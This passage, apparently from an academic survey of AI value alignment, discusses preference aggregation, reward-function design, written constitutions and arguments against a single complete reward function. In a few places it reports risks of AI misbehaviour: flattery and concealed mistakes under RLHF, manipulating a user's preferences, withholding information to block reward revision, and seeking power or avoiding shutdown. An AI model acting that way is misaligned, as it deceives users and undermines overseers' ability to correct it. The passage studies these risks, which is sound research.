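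Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions, including that a policy can vary each feature of its responses independently. Their method estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature, takes the median of these weights, and judges policies pessimistically to allow for uncertainty. An annotator then has little to gain from lying, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and labels grow. The median protects against exaggeration because an annotator whose weight is already above it cannot raise it by claiming a higher one. For the same reason, the median does not reflect how far above it her true weight is.

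## How much has to be supplied by hand

Designers have to decide whether taking the median of annotators' weights is fairer than taking the average, because they cannot infer this from the annotators' answers. All the methods described so far depend on such decisions. These decisions are a method's handcrafted information, which is everything its designers must supply because the data do not determine it.

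The table compares five approaches. "Fixed" means designers decide the matter in advance, and "learned" means the method infers it from data. "Open" means the proposal has no answer, so anyone building it would have to find one. The last column covers written constitutions, which are lists of principles that developers train a model to follow.

| Decision | Coherent extrapolated volition | Armstrong's agenda | MetaEthical.AI | Bradley–Terry reward model | Written constitution |
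|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences count | Fixed: everyone now alive | Fixed: one person. Open for groups | Fixed: the adult brains in the input | Fixed: the annotators | Fixed: the writers and anyone they consult |
| What counts as evidence | Fixed: a model of each mind | Fixed: comparisons in her mental models | Fixed: causal models of brains | Fixed: choices between responses | Fixed: the text |
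| Model of human error | Learned: the AI predicts what people would correct | Learned, mostly from her meta-preferences | Fixed: assume as much rationality as the evidence allows | Fixed: random noise, the same for everyone | Open |
| Idealisation | Fixed: more knowledge, faster thought and so on | Learned: only as much as she wants | Learned from her higher-order standards | Fixed: none | Fixed: whatever reflection went into the text |
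| Scale | Open | Learned for one person. Open between people | Open | Fixed: everyone errs at the same rate | Open |
| Weights | Fixed: equal | Learned for one person. Open between people | Fixed by the rule for merging rankings | Fixed by how many comparisons each person makes | Fixed where the text ranks its principles, otherwise open |
| Which responses or outcomes count as similar | Open | Learned by grouping similar preferences | Fixed in the input | Learned. Fixed if developers correct for near-duplicates | Learned by the model that interprets the text |

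All five approaches fix the first two rows by hand. The cells marked "learned" also involve some handcrafted information, because somebody has to write the learning procedure. Armstrong, for example, uses a person's own meta-preferences to settle most questions about how to sort her preferences. But he builds in a distinction between preferences about the world and preferences about her own identity, because he considers it crucial to get this right even for people who do not draw the line sharply themselves.

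Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model may make decisions without noticing. As Halpern and colleagues explain, using the logistic formula means assuming that people's random errors follow one particular distribution, and a different distribution would lead to a different training objective.

### Why designers cannot hand over these decisions

Designers cannot leave every decision to the people they consult. Baum examines two reasons for wanting an AI to follow society's views. One is fairness, since people should have a say in what affects them. The other is that designers may be unused to ethics and glad to leave it to society. He rejects the second reason because society has many possible aggregate views, not a single one for an AI to discover. Designers determine which view the AI finds when they decide whom to include, how to measure opinions and how to combine them. The fairness argument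 survives in a weaker form, because consulting people can reduce how much designers impose on others but cannot eliminate it.

The choice of whose preferences to include can matter more than any later step. Baum imagines robots that manage farm animals. If the robots learn their values only from people, they may continue the cruelty of factory farming, or make it worse by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. If they also learn from the animals, they may find kinder methods, or conclude that the animals should go free. If AI systems also had a say, anyone who could copy them in large numbers could outvote humanity.

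The way preferences are measured also affects the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present. The annual discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worth nothing. Some of this variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but he attributes much of it to differences in method. Method can also change what is inferred about a single person. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy.

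Designers who ask what people would want after long reflection still need an ethical standard, as Baum points out, to decide how much reflection to allow. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argued carefully from his beliefs about harm to the conclusion that nobody should have children. Baum thinks an AI would do better to learn from such a person's views before he reflected. This judgement itself relies on an ethical standard, which supports Baum's point.

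Some values are also hard to add up. One person may believe that nobody should ever be allowed to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If both refuse all trade-offs, an AI that measures strength of feeling may have to give their opposing views infinite weight. Designers can cap the weights, but that misrepresents what these people believe.

The running example shows why a vote on the rules would not help. Suppose the 100 people in Case I must choose between majority voting, which leads to A, and maximising average utility, which leads to B. Each person cares only about which option the group ends up with. If they decide by majority vote, 51 people choose majority voting. If they decide by average utility, they choose to maximise average utility. Either way, they end up with the rule they used to decide, so the group needs a rule before it can choose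 one.

In Case II, both rules lead to A, so it doesn't matter which one the group starts with. Baum similarly notes that aggregation is irrelevant where people agree. His argument is therefore strongest on questions that divide people. Designers could try several starting points to test how much depends on the choice.

Baum also points out that designers who decide not to consult society face many of the same questions. A utilitarian still has to decide whether future generations, animals and AI systems count. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, he considers people who try to change the result by changing society, for example through fertility policy or even genocide. Designers would need an ethical view to tell harmful manipulation from acceptable attempts to change people's values, and institutions to enforce it.

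### Preferences about how to decide

People also care about how decisions are made. If some of the 51 people in Case I thought it unfair to leave the other 49 with nothing, they might vote for averaging, and the two ways of choosing a rule would then agree. This would end the dispute in practice, but the group would still have relied on some rule to count the votes.

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, show that using such preferences creates its own difficulties. They describe a decision by the information people supply, the rule, and the outcome, and a principle can apply to any of these. "The outcome must be Pareto-optimal" and "the rule must be Pareto-efficient" sound alike, but a rule that isn't Pareto-efficient can still produce a Pareto-optimal outcome by luck, so the decision satisfies only the first principle.

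Voting by Axioms is a procedure that puts principles in order and follows the first one that leaves only one possible outcome. Suppose a town will build either a park or a road, and its residents' opinions may be either X or Y. Ann's principle comes first and allows two rules, "always build the park" and "build the park if X and the road if Y". Bob's principle allows only "build the road if X and the park if Y".

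If X occurs, both of Ann's rules lead to the park, so the town builds it. If Y occurs, her rules disagree, so the town follows Bob's principle and still builds the park. In effect, the town follows the rule "always build the park". If Y occurs, Bob gets the outcome he wanted, but from a rule he does not accept. If his principle had come first, the town would have followed his rule in both cases, so whoever sets the order strongly influences the result.

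### Learning a welfare function from past decisions

Another way to reduce handcrafted information is to learn how to combine people's utilities from someone who already does it. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) ask in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* whether an algorithm could recover a policy maker's idea of fairness from past decisions. Their example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when American health officials made thousands of decisions that helped some people and harmed others, such as closing schools, which protected medically vulnerable people but hurt students and parents.

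They assume that the policy maker gives every option a score called a weighted power mean:

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + w_d·u_dᵖ)^(1/p).

Here u₁ to u_d are the utilities of d people, and w₁ to w_d are their weights, which add up to 1. The number p determines how much inequality matters. At p = 1 the score is the weighted average of the utilities. As p falls, the worst-off people count for more. At p = 0 the score is a weighted product of the utilities, known as Nash welfare, and at minus infinity only the worst-off person counts.

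One decision can rule out many values of p. Suppose an official who weights two people equally must choose between giving them utilities of 3 and 0, or 1 each. The average favours the unequal option and the minimum favours the equal one. The two options score the same when p is about 0.63, so an official who chooses the equal option must have a lower p.

But one decision is not enough to infer both p and the weights. If an official chooses A over B in Case I, she may be maximising a weighted average in which each of the 51 people counts for more than 9.6 times as much as each of the 49. Or she may give everyone equal weight and have a p above about 30.7, which means she cares almost exclusively about the best-off. Further decisions about other people and utilities could distinguish between these explanations.

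Pardeshi and colleagues prove that an algorithm needs a manageable number of decisions to learn from. If it knows the weights and sees only which of two options the official prefers, the number grows with the logarithm of the number of people, d, so squaring the population roughly doubles it. If the algorithm must also learn the weights, the number grows as d log d. If the official picks the wrong option with probability ρ, the bound on the number of decisions grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 when a quarter of her choices are wrong and 25 when 40% are wrong.

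Pardeshi and colleagues tested an algorithm on data from an American charity that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how each of 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipients valued the organisations that might receive a donation, based on features such as travel time and local poverty. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a value of p and random weights, used them to simulate a policy maker's judgements, and added noise. The algorithm tried many values of p and adjusted the weights for each. It came closer to the true weights with more data and less noise. It recovered p less reliably from comparisons than from numerical scores, at least when p was negative.

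The experiment shows that an algorithm can recover a welfare function of this kind if one exists. It provides no evidence that the charity or any health official has one, because the researchers simulated all the judgements.

Much also has to be supplied by hand. Somebody must list the people affected and estimate their utilities on one scale, since the learned weights are meaningless without a shared scale. A shared scale is unnecessary when p = 0, because doubling one person's utilities then multiplies every option's score by the same factor, but each person's utilities still need a meaningful zero. Pardeshi and colleagues also take the family of power means as given, citing a proof that only these functions satisfy a set of reasonable conditions. A designer who uses the family therefore has to accept those conditions.

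The most important decision is whose judgement to imitate. The theorem about planners and reward functions applies to an official's decisions as it does to anyone's behaviour, so the algorithm needs an assumption about her errors. Pardeshi and colleagues assume they are random. If she systematically neglected a minority, the algorithm would learn low weights for its members. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that restricting the search to power means reduces the risk of learning the wrong function, but this family includes functions that give some people almost no weight.

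To learn which officials to imitate, an algorithm would need examples of officials that somebody had labelled good or bad. Another algorithm could learn from the labeller's past decisions, but then a designer would have to decide why that labeller deserved trust. The regress stops where designers accept somebody's judgement without deriving it from anyone else's. They can choose where it stops, and a good choice may need only a short instruction, but they can't replace that instruction with any amount of data.

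### What language models already know

Armstrong thinks that designers will have to build in a theory of mind, meaning the ability to infer what people want from their behaviour. In a short summary, *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, he argues that people use this ability without being able to explain it, so it will be very hard to give to a machine and designers must do so deliberately. A reader objected that the same argument would apply to recognising cats in pictures, which general learning methods do better than handwritten rules. According to the reply, such methods might also work for theory of mind with the right training data, but they would not settle preferences that are underdefined.

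Another reader suggested inferring a person's preferences under several theories of mind and keeping only the conclusions shared by all of them, which could make the results more robust. But if the theories included every possible planner, they would have no conclusions in common, so designers would first have to choose which theories were plausible.

Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe each other's motives, excuses and mistakes. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that these models already supply much of what early writers on AI safety thought would be missing. He mainly criticises Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who he says expected it to be difficult both to specify a function that matches human judgements about outcomes and to get an AI to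 care about maximising it. Barnett claims progress only on specifying the function.

In one of Yudkowsky's old examples, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building. A genie that only moves her as far as possible from the building might throw her out of it, because the wish leaves out everything else her child cares about. Barnett points out that GPT-4, then a recent OpenAI model, usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He expected that people would soon be able to use a similar model as a function that judges whether any outcome is good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person, and he offered to bet against anyone who doubted it. He considers such a function more useful than an AI that merely understands human values, because that AI might lie about them or stay silent.

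Yudkowsky's side replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. They had stressed the complexity of human wishes because designers have to get something equally complex into the AI's own preferences, which makes an already unreliable process more dangerous. Another commenter noted that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its preferences.

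Barnett accepts the distinction between knowing and caring, but thinks MIRI's writers had also considered the function itself hard to specify. He quotes a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares describes an enchanted broom that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic fictional depiction of AI and said the broom's objective left out other things its owner cared about. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early, and that this had changed some of their views. A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his careless wording, which had led many readers to think he was accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would never understand human values.

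Another objection is that ordinary human judgement may not be accurate enough. One commenter argued that a more powerful optimiser needs a more exact objective. Barnett replied that humanity could survive advanced AI without specifying anything like its full extrapolated volition. He may be right about survival, since almost everyone agrees that the mother should leave the building unhurt. But a complete reward function also has to rank outcomes that ordinary people disagree about or have no opinion on.

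For those outcomes, predicting people's judgements does not settle which judgements should count. Suppose a language model can perfectly predict the judgements of the 100 people in the running example. Its answer should be A if we ask which option a majority prefers to each of the others, and B if we ask which option the fewest people rank last. Both answers are accurate, and which one we get depends on the question we choose. The same is true if we ask what people would say after a year of reflection, or what moral philosophers would say. We could ask the model which question is best, but relying on its answer would be another decision about whose judgement to trust.

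Language models may still greatly reduce the amount that designers have to write. They can predict which actions people would regard as mistakes, so designers may no longer need to describe every human bias. Instead, designers need an assumption such as "trust what people write about mistakes, unless there is reason to think they are lying". Similarly, according to an Arbital page that Barnett quotes, a program that could work out the true human values from all the available evidence would plausibly be much shorter than one that listed them. The page added that, as of 2017, no formal proposal for such a program had survived criticism.

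### Written principles and public input

AI companies now combine what a model has already learned with written instructions, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. These documents can be short because the model has learned roughly what people mean by words like "honest" or "harmful". The handcrafted information is also easier to see than in a reward model, since anyone can read the text and object to it.

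A constitution does not remove the problem of aggregation, however. Halpern and colleagues observe that it is itself made by combining people's views about principles, and that somebody must still use discretion when the principles conflict. Suppose a constitution required an AI to respect the majority and to avoid options that many people consider the worst. In the running example, respecting the majority favours A, but 49 people rank A last. The writers could put the principles in order, as in Voting by Axioms, or let the model weigh them. In the second case, the model's training determines the weights, and perhaps nobody knows what they are.

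Absolute prohibitions make a text more predictable, but two of them can conflict, as in Baum's example of pollution and driving. Even without a conflict, someone has to decide which cases a principle covers. For example, it is unclear whether "Do not help people to harm others" covers lawful but unhealthy products.

Companies have also asked members of the public which principles a model should follow. This gives more people a say, but the organisers still make all three decisions Baum describes. They choose whom to invite, whether people write their own principles or vote on a list, and how much support a principle needs. If the 100 people in the running example voted on principles, "never choose C over B" would pass unanimously, while "choose A over B" would get 51%. A 90% threshold would exclude the second, but the model would still have to choose between A and B, and either the developers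 or the model would have to decide how.

Organisers who don't decide how to weight people's contributions may end up with a weighting they would not have chosen. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, so those who talked to it most had the most influence. A small group used this to teach it obscenities that many other people did not want. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

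## Arguments against aiming at a complete reward function

Several researchers argue that designers should aim at something other than a complete reward function. Some doubt that people's values fit into one function, some think that maximising any function people could write is dangerous, and others object only to fixing the function in advance.

### Small omissions and strong optimisation

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are scarce, which the example represents by limiting the sum of the squares of the four amounts to 100. Community well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

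Suppose the site starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. As the system raises revenue and engagement, the total climbs to 20, when all four amounts are 5, and then falls. The objective reaches its maximum when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero, for a total of only 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general theorem about such cases. Its premises are:

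1. A person's utility rises with every attribute she values, but the system's objective ignores at least one of them.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources.
3. For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if we push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
4. An ignored attribute can fall far enough.
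5. The system keeps pushing its objective towards the highest possible value.

The system will therefore eventually bring the person below any given level of utility. As long as an ignored attribute is above its minimum, the system can trade a little of it for more of something in the objective. The result doesn't depend on how the system optimises or on which attributes the designers chose. If the third premise fails, the result doesn't hold for at least one incomplete objective. That premise holds if, roughly, each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses.

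The theorem concerns reward functions that leave something out, so it does not apply to a complete one, or to one that includes everything with slightly wrong weights. In this model, omitting something is far worse than weighting it imprecisely. If the website's objective counted all four amounts but overvalued revenue by 10%, maximising it would still produce a total of 19.98 out of 20.

Small errors matter more in other models. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through a stepping stone on its way to a valuable goal. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the reward function mistakenly gives the stepping stone a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent gets more reward on average by staying at the stepping stone forever. Similarly, a machine that valued money slightly for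 its own sake might save and never spend.

The best reply to the theorem is to change how people use the objective. If the system held every ignored attribute constant, any gain in its objective would be a real gain, but it would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people could revise the objective as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the scarce resource it uses. On the website, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity at first because they are in short supply, so the designers' initial objective is right. It stops being right when all four amounts reach 5, and the designers should then change it or switch the system off.

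This works only if the system wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react, and never stops them from changing its objective. Without the assumption about waste, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. Several works cited in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discuss another option, which is to limit how strongly the system optimises.

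### Preferences that machines can change

A reward function can accurately represent a person's preferences only if those preferences exist. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while being asked about them. People like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same. Their answers can depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Making a choice can also change what people want, since they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

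The same review also reports evidence that preferences are partly stable and shared. Choosing changes preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with, and people in many cultures organise their values around the same few dimensions, such as security and benevolence. Designers could therefore treat the effects of wording as errors and look for the stable values underneath. But calling these effects errors assumes that there is a right answer, and neither "90% survive" nor "10% die" is more neutral than the other.

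The problem gets worse when the machine affects what people want. In Case I of the running example, the best option is B, with an average utility of 0.949. If the machine could persuade the 49 people who value A at 0 to value it at 1, choosing A would give an average of 1. A machine that maximised people's satisfaction would therefore try to change their minds.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function depends on his state of mind. Bob initially rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but after one exposure he believes them and rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings at each moment loses 100 on the first step but is ahead by the third, so over three or more steps it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob would want the system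 never to do this, while the converted Bob would want it always to. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under both reward functions.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose in such situations.

| Whose judgement the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
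| The person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier selves, so almost any influence can pay |
| The person as she is at the start | Can lock in her first preferences or make her later self miserable |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her to develop better preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, provided the AI does not alter how her preferences develop | Often permits nothing but inaction |
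| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One version of her that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose the version, and serving it can still change her |
| Every version she could become, each of which must find the AI's policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Serving a person's initial preferences can fail badly, even though it sounds cautious. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of serving the version of a person's preferences that designers consider correct. Carroll and colleagues think the usual form of RLHF resembles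 serving a person's final preferences, because annotators judge a response after reading it. Training can then favour flattery, a confident tone or the concealment of mistakes.

Each of these objectives is still a single function that assigns a number to a whole history, including the history of the person's preferences. So the argument shows that designers who knew all of a person's present and possible preferences would still have to decide which of them should count, not that no such function exists. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a child who hates piano lessons and grows up to love them, and many people would approve of that influence. Designers therefore need to make a moral judgement to tell education from manipulation, because the numbers can be the same for both.

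Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose preferences change, usually in ways that both sides find acceptable, without having a general theory of how to do it. AI systems might learn to make similar compromises. This is a good reply to the claim that helpful AI is impossible, but acceptable compromises are not enough for a complete reward function, which has to rank outcomes correctly.

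### Values that no single scale can rank

Even stable preferences may be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good. If she did think them equally good, a slight improvement to one, such as a small pay rise abroad, would make her prefer it, but she may remain just as torn.

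No pair of numbers can describe her attitude. If the two options had equal numbers, the pay rise would make emigrating better, and if the numbers were unequal, she would have had a preference from the start. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that a person can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. One objection is that she does have a preference but hasn't worked it out yet. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences appear to be incomplete.

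A more ambitious answer is that gaps are irrational because they expose her to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable but together leave her worse off. Suppose she has the job abroad. She has no preference between it and staying, so she may give it up and stay. She has no preference between staying and the same job at slightly lower pay, so she may then take the lower-paid job. She now has her original job at lower pay. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the most thorough version of this argument. He uses money pumps to defend completeness, then uses completeness to defend the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

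Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, points out that she can protect herself without completing her preferences, by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid job, she would refuse the worse-paid one. Sami Petersen has formalized this idea as a rule that makes agents with incomplete preferences immune to money pumps.

A drawback of the rule is that it makes her choices depend on the past. Gustafsson assumes that a rational person looks only at the options still ahead of her, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule gives reason to doubt that assumption. After she has given up the better-paid job, she also acts as if staying were better than the worse-paid job, although she had no such preference before. She therefore ends up making some of the commitments that a complete ranking would have contained, but which ones she makes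 depends on the order of the offers.

A more practical reply is that designers could pick a complete and coherent ranking that agrees with every preference a person has, and have a machine maximise it. Many decision theorists require only that such a ranking exist, in which case they call her preferences coherently extendible. The machine would respect all her actual preferences, but where she has none, it would treat the designers' choice as hers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such a system might steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had made up their minds.

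### Whether capable AI must maximise something

Money pumps also appear in an argument for inferring a single reward function. If any sufficiently capable AI will have coherent preferences, and if an agent with coherent preferences acts as though it were maximising expected utility, then advanced AI will maximise some function, and people should supply the right one.

Rohin Shah, who defined ambitious value learning, challenged this reasoning in 2018. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, he and others observed that a utility function can describe almost any behaviour, even that of an "agent" that does nothing. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann pair a rational planner with a reward function that rewards whatever the agent does. We can therefore infer very little about what an AI will do from the fact that it acts "as though" it maximises utility, and a capable AI need not contain an explicit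 utility function or pursue any goal in the wider world.

Computing power is another obstacle. Modibo Camara proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient procedure can make choices that meet the conditions of rationality for a large class of utility functions. An AI with limited resources may do better with rough methods. Many useful systems also have bounded tasks. A theorem prover or a route planner, for example, stops when it finds an answer or runs out of time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers might build even very advanced AI by combining such tools.

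This shows that developers have alternatives, though they may not use them. Companies want general assistants that keep running across many tasks, and people may give these assistants long-term goals. An assistant that adds up its reward over all the tasks it receives has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Earlier researchers have shown that maximisers of a wide range of utility functions would seek power and avoid being switched off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that such maximisers cannot be made safe, and they mention keeping a system uncertain about its objective as one possible method.

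### Impossibility theorems about populations

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that an AI that makes important decisions about human lives should not have a definite utility function, because any such function would violate at least one strong moral intuition. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about how to rank populations of different sizes.

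| Population | Who lives, and how well |
|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people with welfare 100 |
| Q | The same 1,000 with welfare 101, and a million others with welfare 1 |
| R | 1,001,000 people with welfare 2 |
| S | 1,001,000 people with welfare 3 |

Each of the following judgements seems reasonable:

- Q is no worse than P, because the original people gain and the extra lives are worth living.
- R is at least as good as Q, because it is perfectly equal and almost everyone has more.
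- S is better than R, because everyone has more.
- P is at least as good as S, because a population with excellent lives is at least as good as one in which everyone's life is barely worth living.

The first three judgements imply that S is better than P, which contradicts the last. A function that adds up welfare contradicts the last judgement, since the total is 100,000 for P and 3,003,000 for S. A function that averages welfare contradicts the first, since the average falls from 100 in P to about 1.1 in Q. The conflict doesn't depend on these exact numbers, because Arrhenius proves that no complete ranking can meet all the conditions behind these judgements.

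The example already assumes that people's utilities are comparable, so this way of avoiding Arrow's theorem doesn't help here. Learning from human judgements doesn't help either, because a supervisor who compares the populations two at a time may endorse all four judgements, and her answers then form a cycle. This is much like a Condorcet cycle, but within one person's judgements.

The most direct reply is to reject one of the intuitions. Some philosophers, for example, accept the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build any one of these controversial views into an AI when there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement.

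He prefers objectives that contain uncertainty. A partial ranking, for example, could leave some pairs of populations unranked. But it must leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because if only one were open, the other three would settle it. Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement must have a 25% or higher probability of being violated.

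However, an AI that is uncertain about the ranking still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could ask for supervision, do nothing, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but admits that none of these is ideal. If the AI instead gave each possible ranking numerical values and maximised their weighted average, the theorem would apply to that average because it would be another definite function.

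Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that a powerful agent with a definite, open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while one that is uncertain about its objective will do so only if they threaten a wide range of objectives. The theorems apply equally to governments, which already make decisions that affect how many people will live and how well. If a definite ranking is unacceptable for an AI, part of the reason must be that an AI would apply it more rigidly or on a larger scale than a government would.

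### Rewards as contracts

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The parties probably did not intend this seemingly complete contract to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with such contracts. Economists and lawyers have long recognised that contracts can rarely cover every contingency. People can't foresee everything, thinking through and drafting each clause takes time and money, and some facts are impossible to describe clearly or to verify in court.

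Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in AI for each of these reasons. Designers overlook circumstances, run out of time and money, and want to reward things that no known technique can teach a machine to recognise. Misspecification is therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Gaps are also harder to see in a reward function than in a contract. The parties to a contract can see that it has no clause about hurricanes, but a reward function gives a number to every outcome, so its gaps are wrong numbers that look like all the others.

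One objection to comparing AI systems with human contractors is that contractors have interests of their own. A supplier may exploit a gap in a contract to save money, but an AI has only the goals its designers give it, so it seems to have no reason to do the same. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict of interest arises as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want, because the AI then does well by its own reward at people's expense. A powerful system that expected its designers to rewrite its reward might even withhold information to stop them.

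A better objection is that a contract works without covering every case. Courts fill its gaps with terms from law and custom, and most people know without asking a lawyer that a buyer shouldn't have to pay for rotten peas, even if the contract doesn't say so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in its instructions in the same way. Modern language models make this more plausible than it was in 2018. But a system that interprets its instructions case by case isn't maximising a function that somebody completed in advance.

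Some contracts are incomplete on purpose. If the parties expect to learn something important later, they may do better to leave a question open and renegotiate. This would be true even if drafting cost nothing. AI designers face the same choice between settling a question now and waiting until they know more.

### Fair principles and true ones

Gabriel objects on political grounds to looking for the correct objective. People disagree deeply about morality, and someone who encodes one moral theory in a powerful machine imposes it on everyone who rejects it. That would be an imposition even if the theory were true, because those who reject it could see no reason to accept the result. He would therefore look for fair principles instead.

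Gabriel observes that reinforcement learning, which maximises a total over time, fits theories such as utilitarianism more easily than theories based on rights. In those theories, no amount of benefit to others can justify violating a right. Designers could add rights as constraints, but the most promising technique he found requires them to specify the constraints fully in advance, and even then the system respects them only approximately. He therefore doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and then add whatever values society chooses.

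Critics can reply that people also disagree about fairness. A libertarian and a socialist may each reject the other's idea of a fair procedure, and somebody has to decide between them. A fair compromise can be morally wrong, as many widely accepted practices have been. Gabriel himself stresses that people can be mistaken about values, so he thinks data about their choices cannot determine what an AI should do.

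These replies show that fairness doesn't remove the need for moral judgement, but people often accept a procedure even when they dislike its result. In the running example, the 49 people who rank A last might accept A after a vote they considered fair, but they would have no such reason to accept it from a designer who claimed to know that A was best. A fair procedure could even choose a single reward function, which people would have agreed to use and could agree to change.

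### What each argument rules out

A complete reward function is a single function that is safe to maximise and that designers finalise before the machine acts. The arguments against aiming for such a function concern different parts of this definition.

| Argument | What it tells against | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted attributes | Maximising a function that leaves something out | Maximising a function that leaves nothing out, or revising an incomplete one in time |
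| Changing preferences | Any single function that preferences alone are meant to determine | A function of whole histories that somebody chooses on moral grounds |
| Incommensurable values | Any single function that claims to match people's values exactly | A complete ranking that fills the gaps by choice |
| Population ethics | Any single function that is meant to respect all our strong intuitions | A function that gives one of them up |
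| Shah's argument | Only the claim that advanced AI has to be a maximiser | Building a maximiser anyway |
| Incomplete contracts | Only fixing the function in advance | A function that people extend and correct |
| Fair principles | Any single function imposed as the true one | A function chosen by a fair procedure |

Designers can write a rule that ranks everything, but if the arguments against a single function are right, no such rule could be correct in every comparison. The harm from incorrect comparisons depends on how strongly the machine optimises and whether people can still change its objective. A user can ignore a machine that recommends one of two careers that are on a par, but if the machine reorganises a society around its answer, people may be unable to undo the change.

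Revising the function as people learn more is the natural response to omissions and unforeseen cases, but it conflicts with the argument about changing preferences. People revise an objective based on what they currently want, which the machine may have influenced. If the designers asked Bob for new instructions after his conversion, he would tell them to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

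## Methods that do not fit a single reward

If no single reward function can rank every outcome correctly, developers could try training an AI system directly on comparisons, fitting several reward functions, or fitting a separate one for each user. They could also keep the system uncertain about its objective, or replace the objective with agreed norms. People would still want different things, so it matters whether each method removes the choice of an aggregation rule or only moves it.

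### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts what share of people prefer one to the other. Because the preference model does not score each response separately, it can represent a Condorcet cycle. It also depends less on which responses annotators compared, because given enough data, its prediction for one pair stays the same whatever other pairs are in the dataset.

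Without scores, training needs a different goal, and Munos and colleagues take theirs from game theory. Two policies, π and π′, each answer the same prompt. The payoff to π, written P(π over π′), is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer, and π′ gets the rest. Training looks for the policy that does best against its most damaging rival:

max over π of (min over π′ of P(π over π′)).

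If both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The policy wins at least half the time against any rival, counting a tie as half a win.

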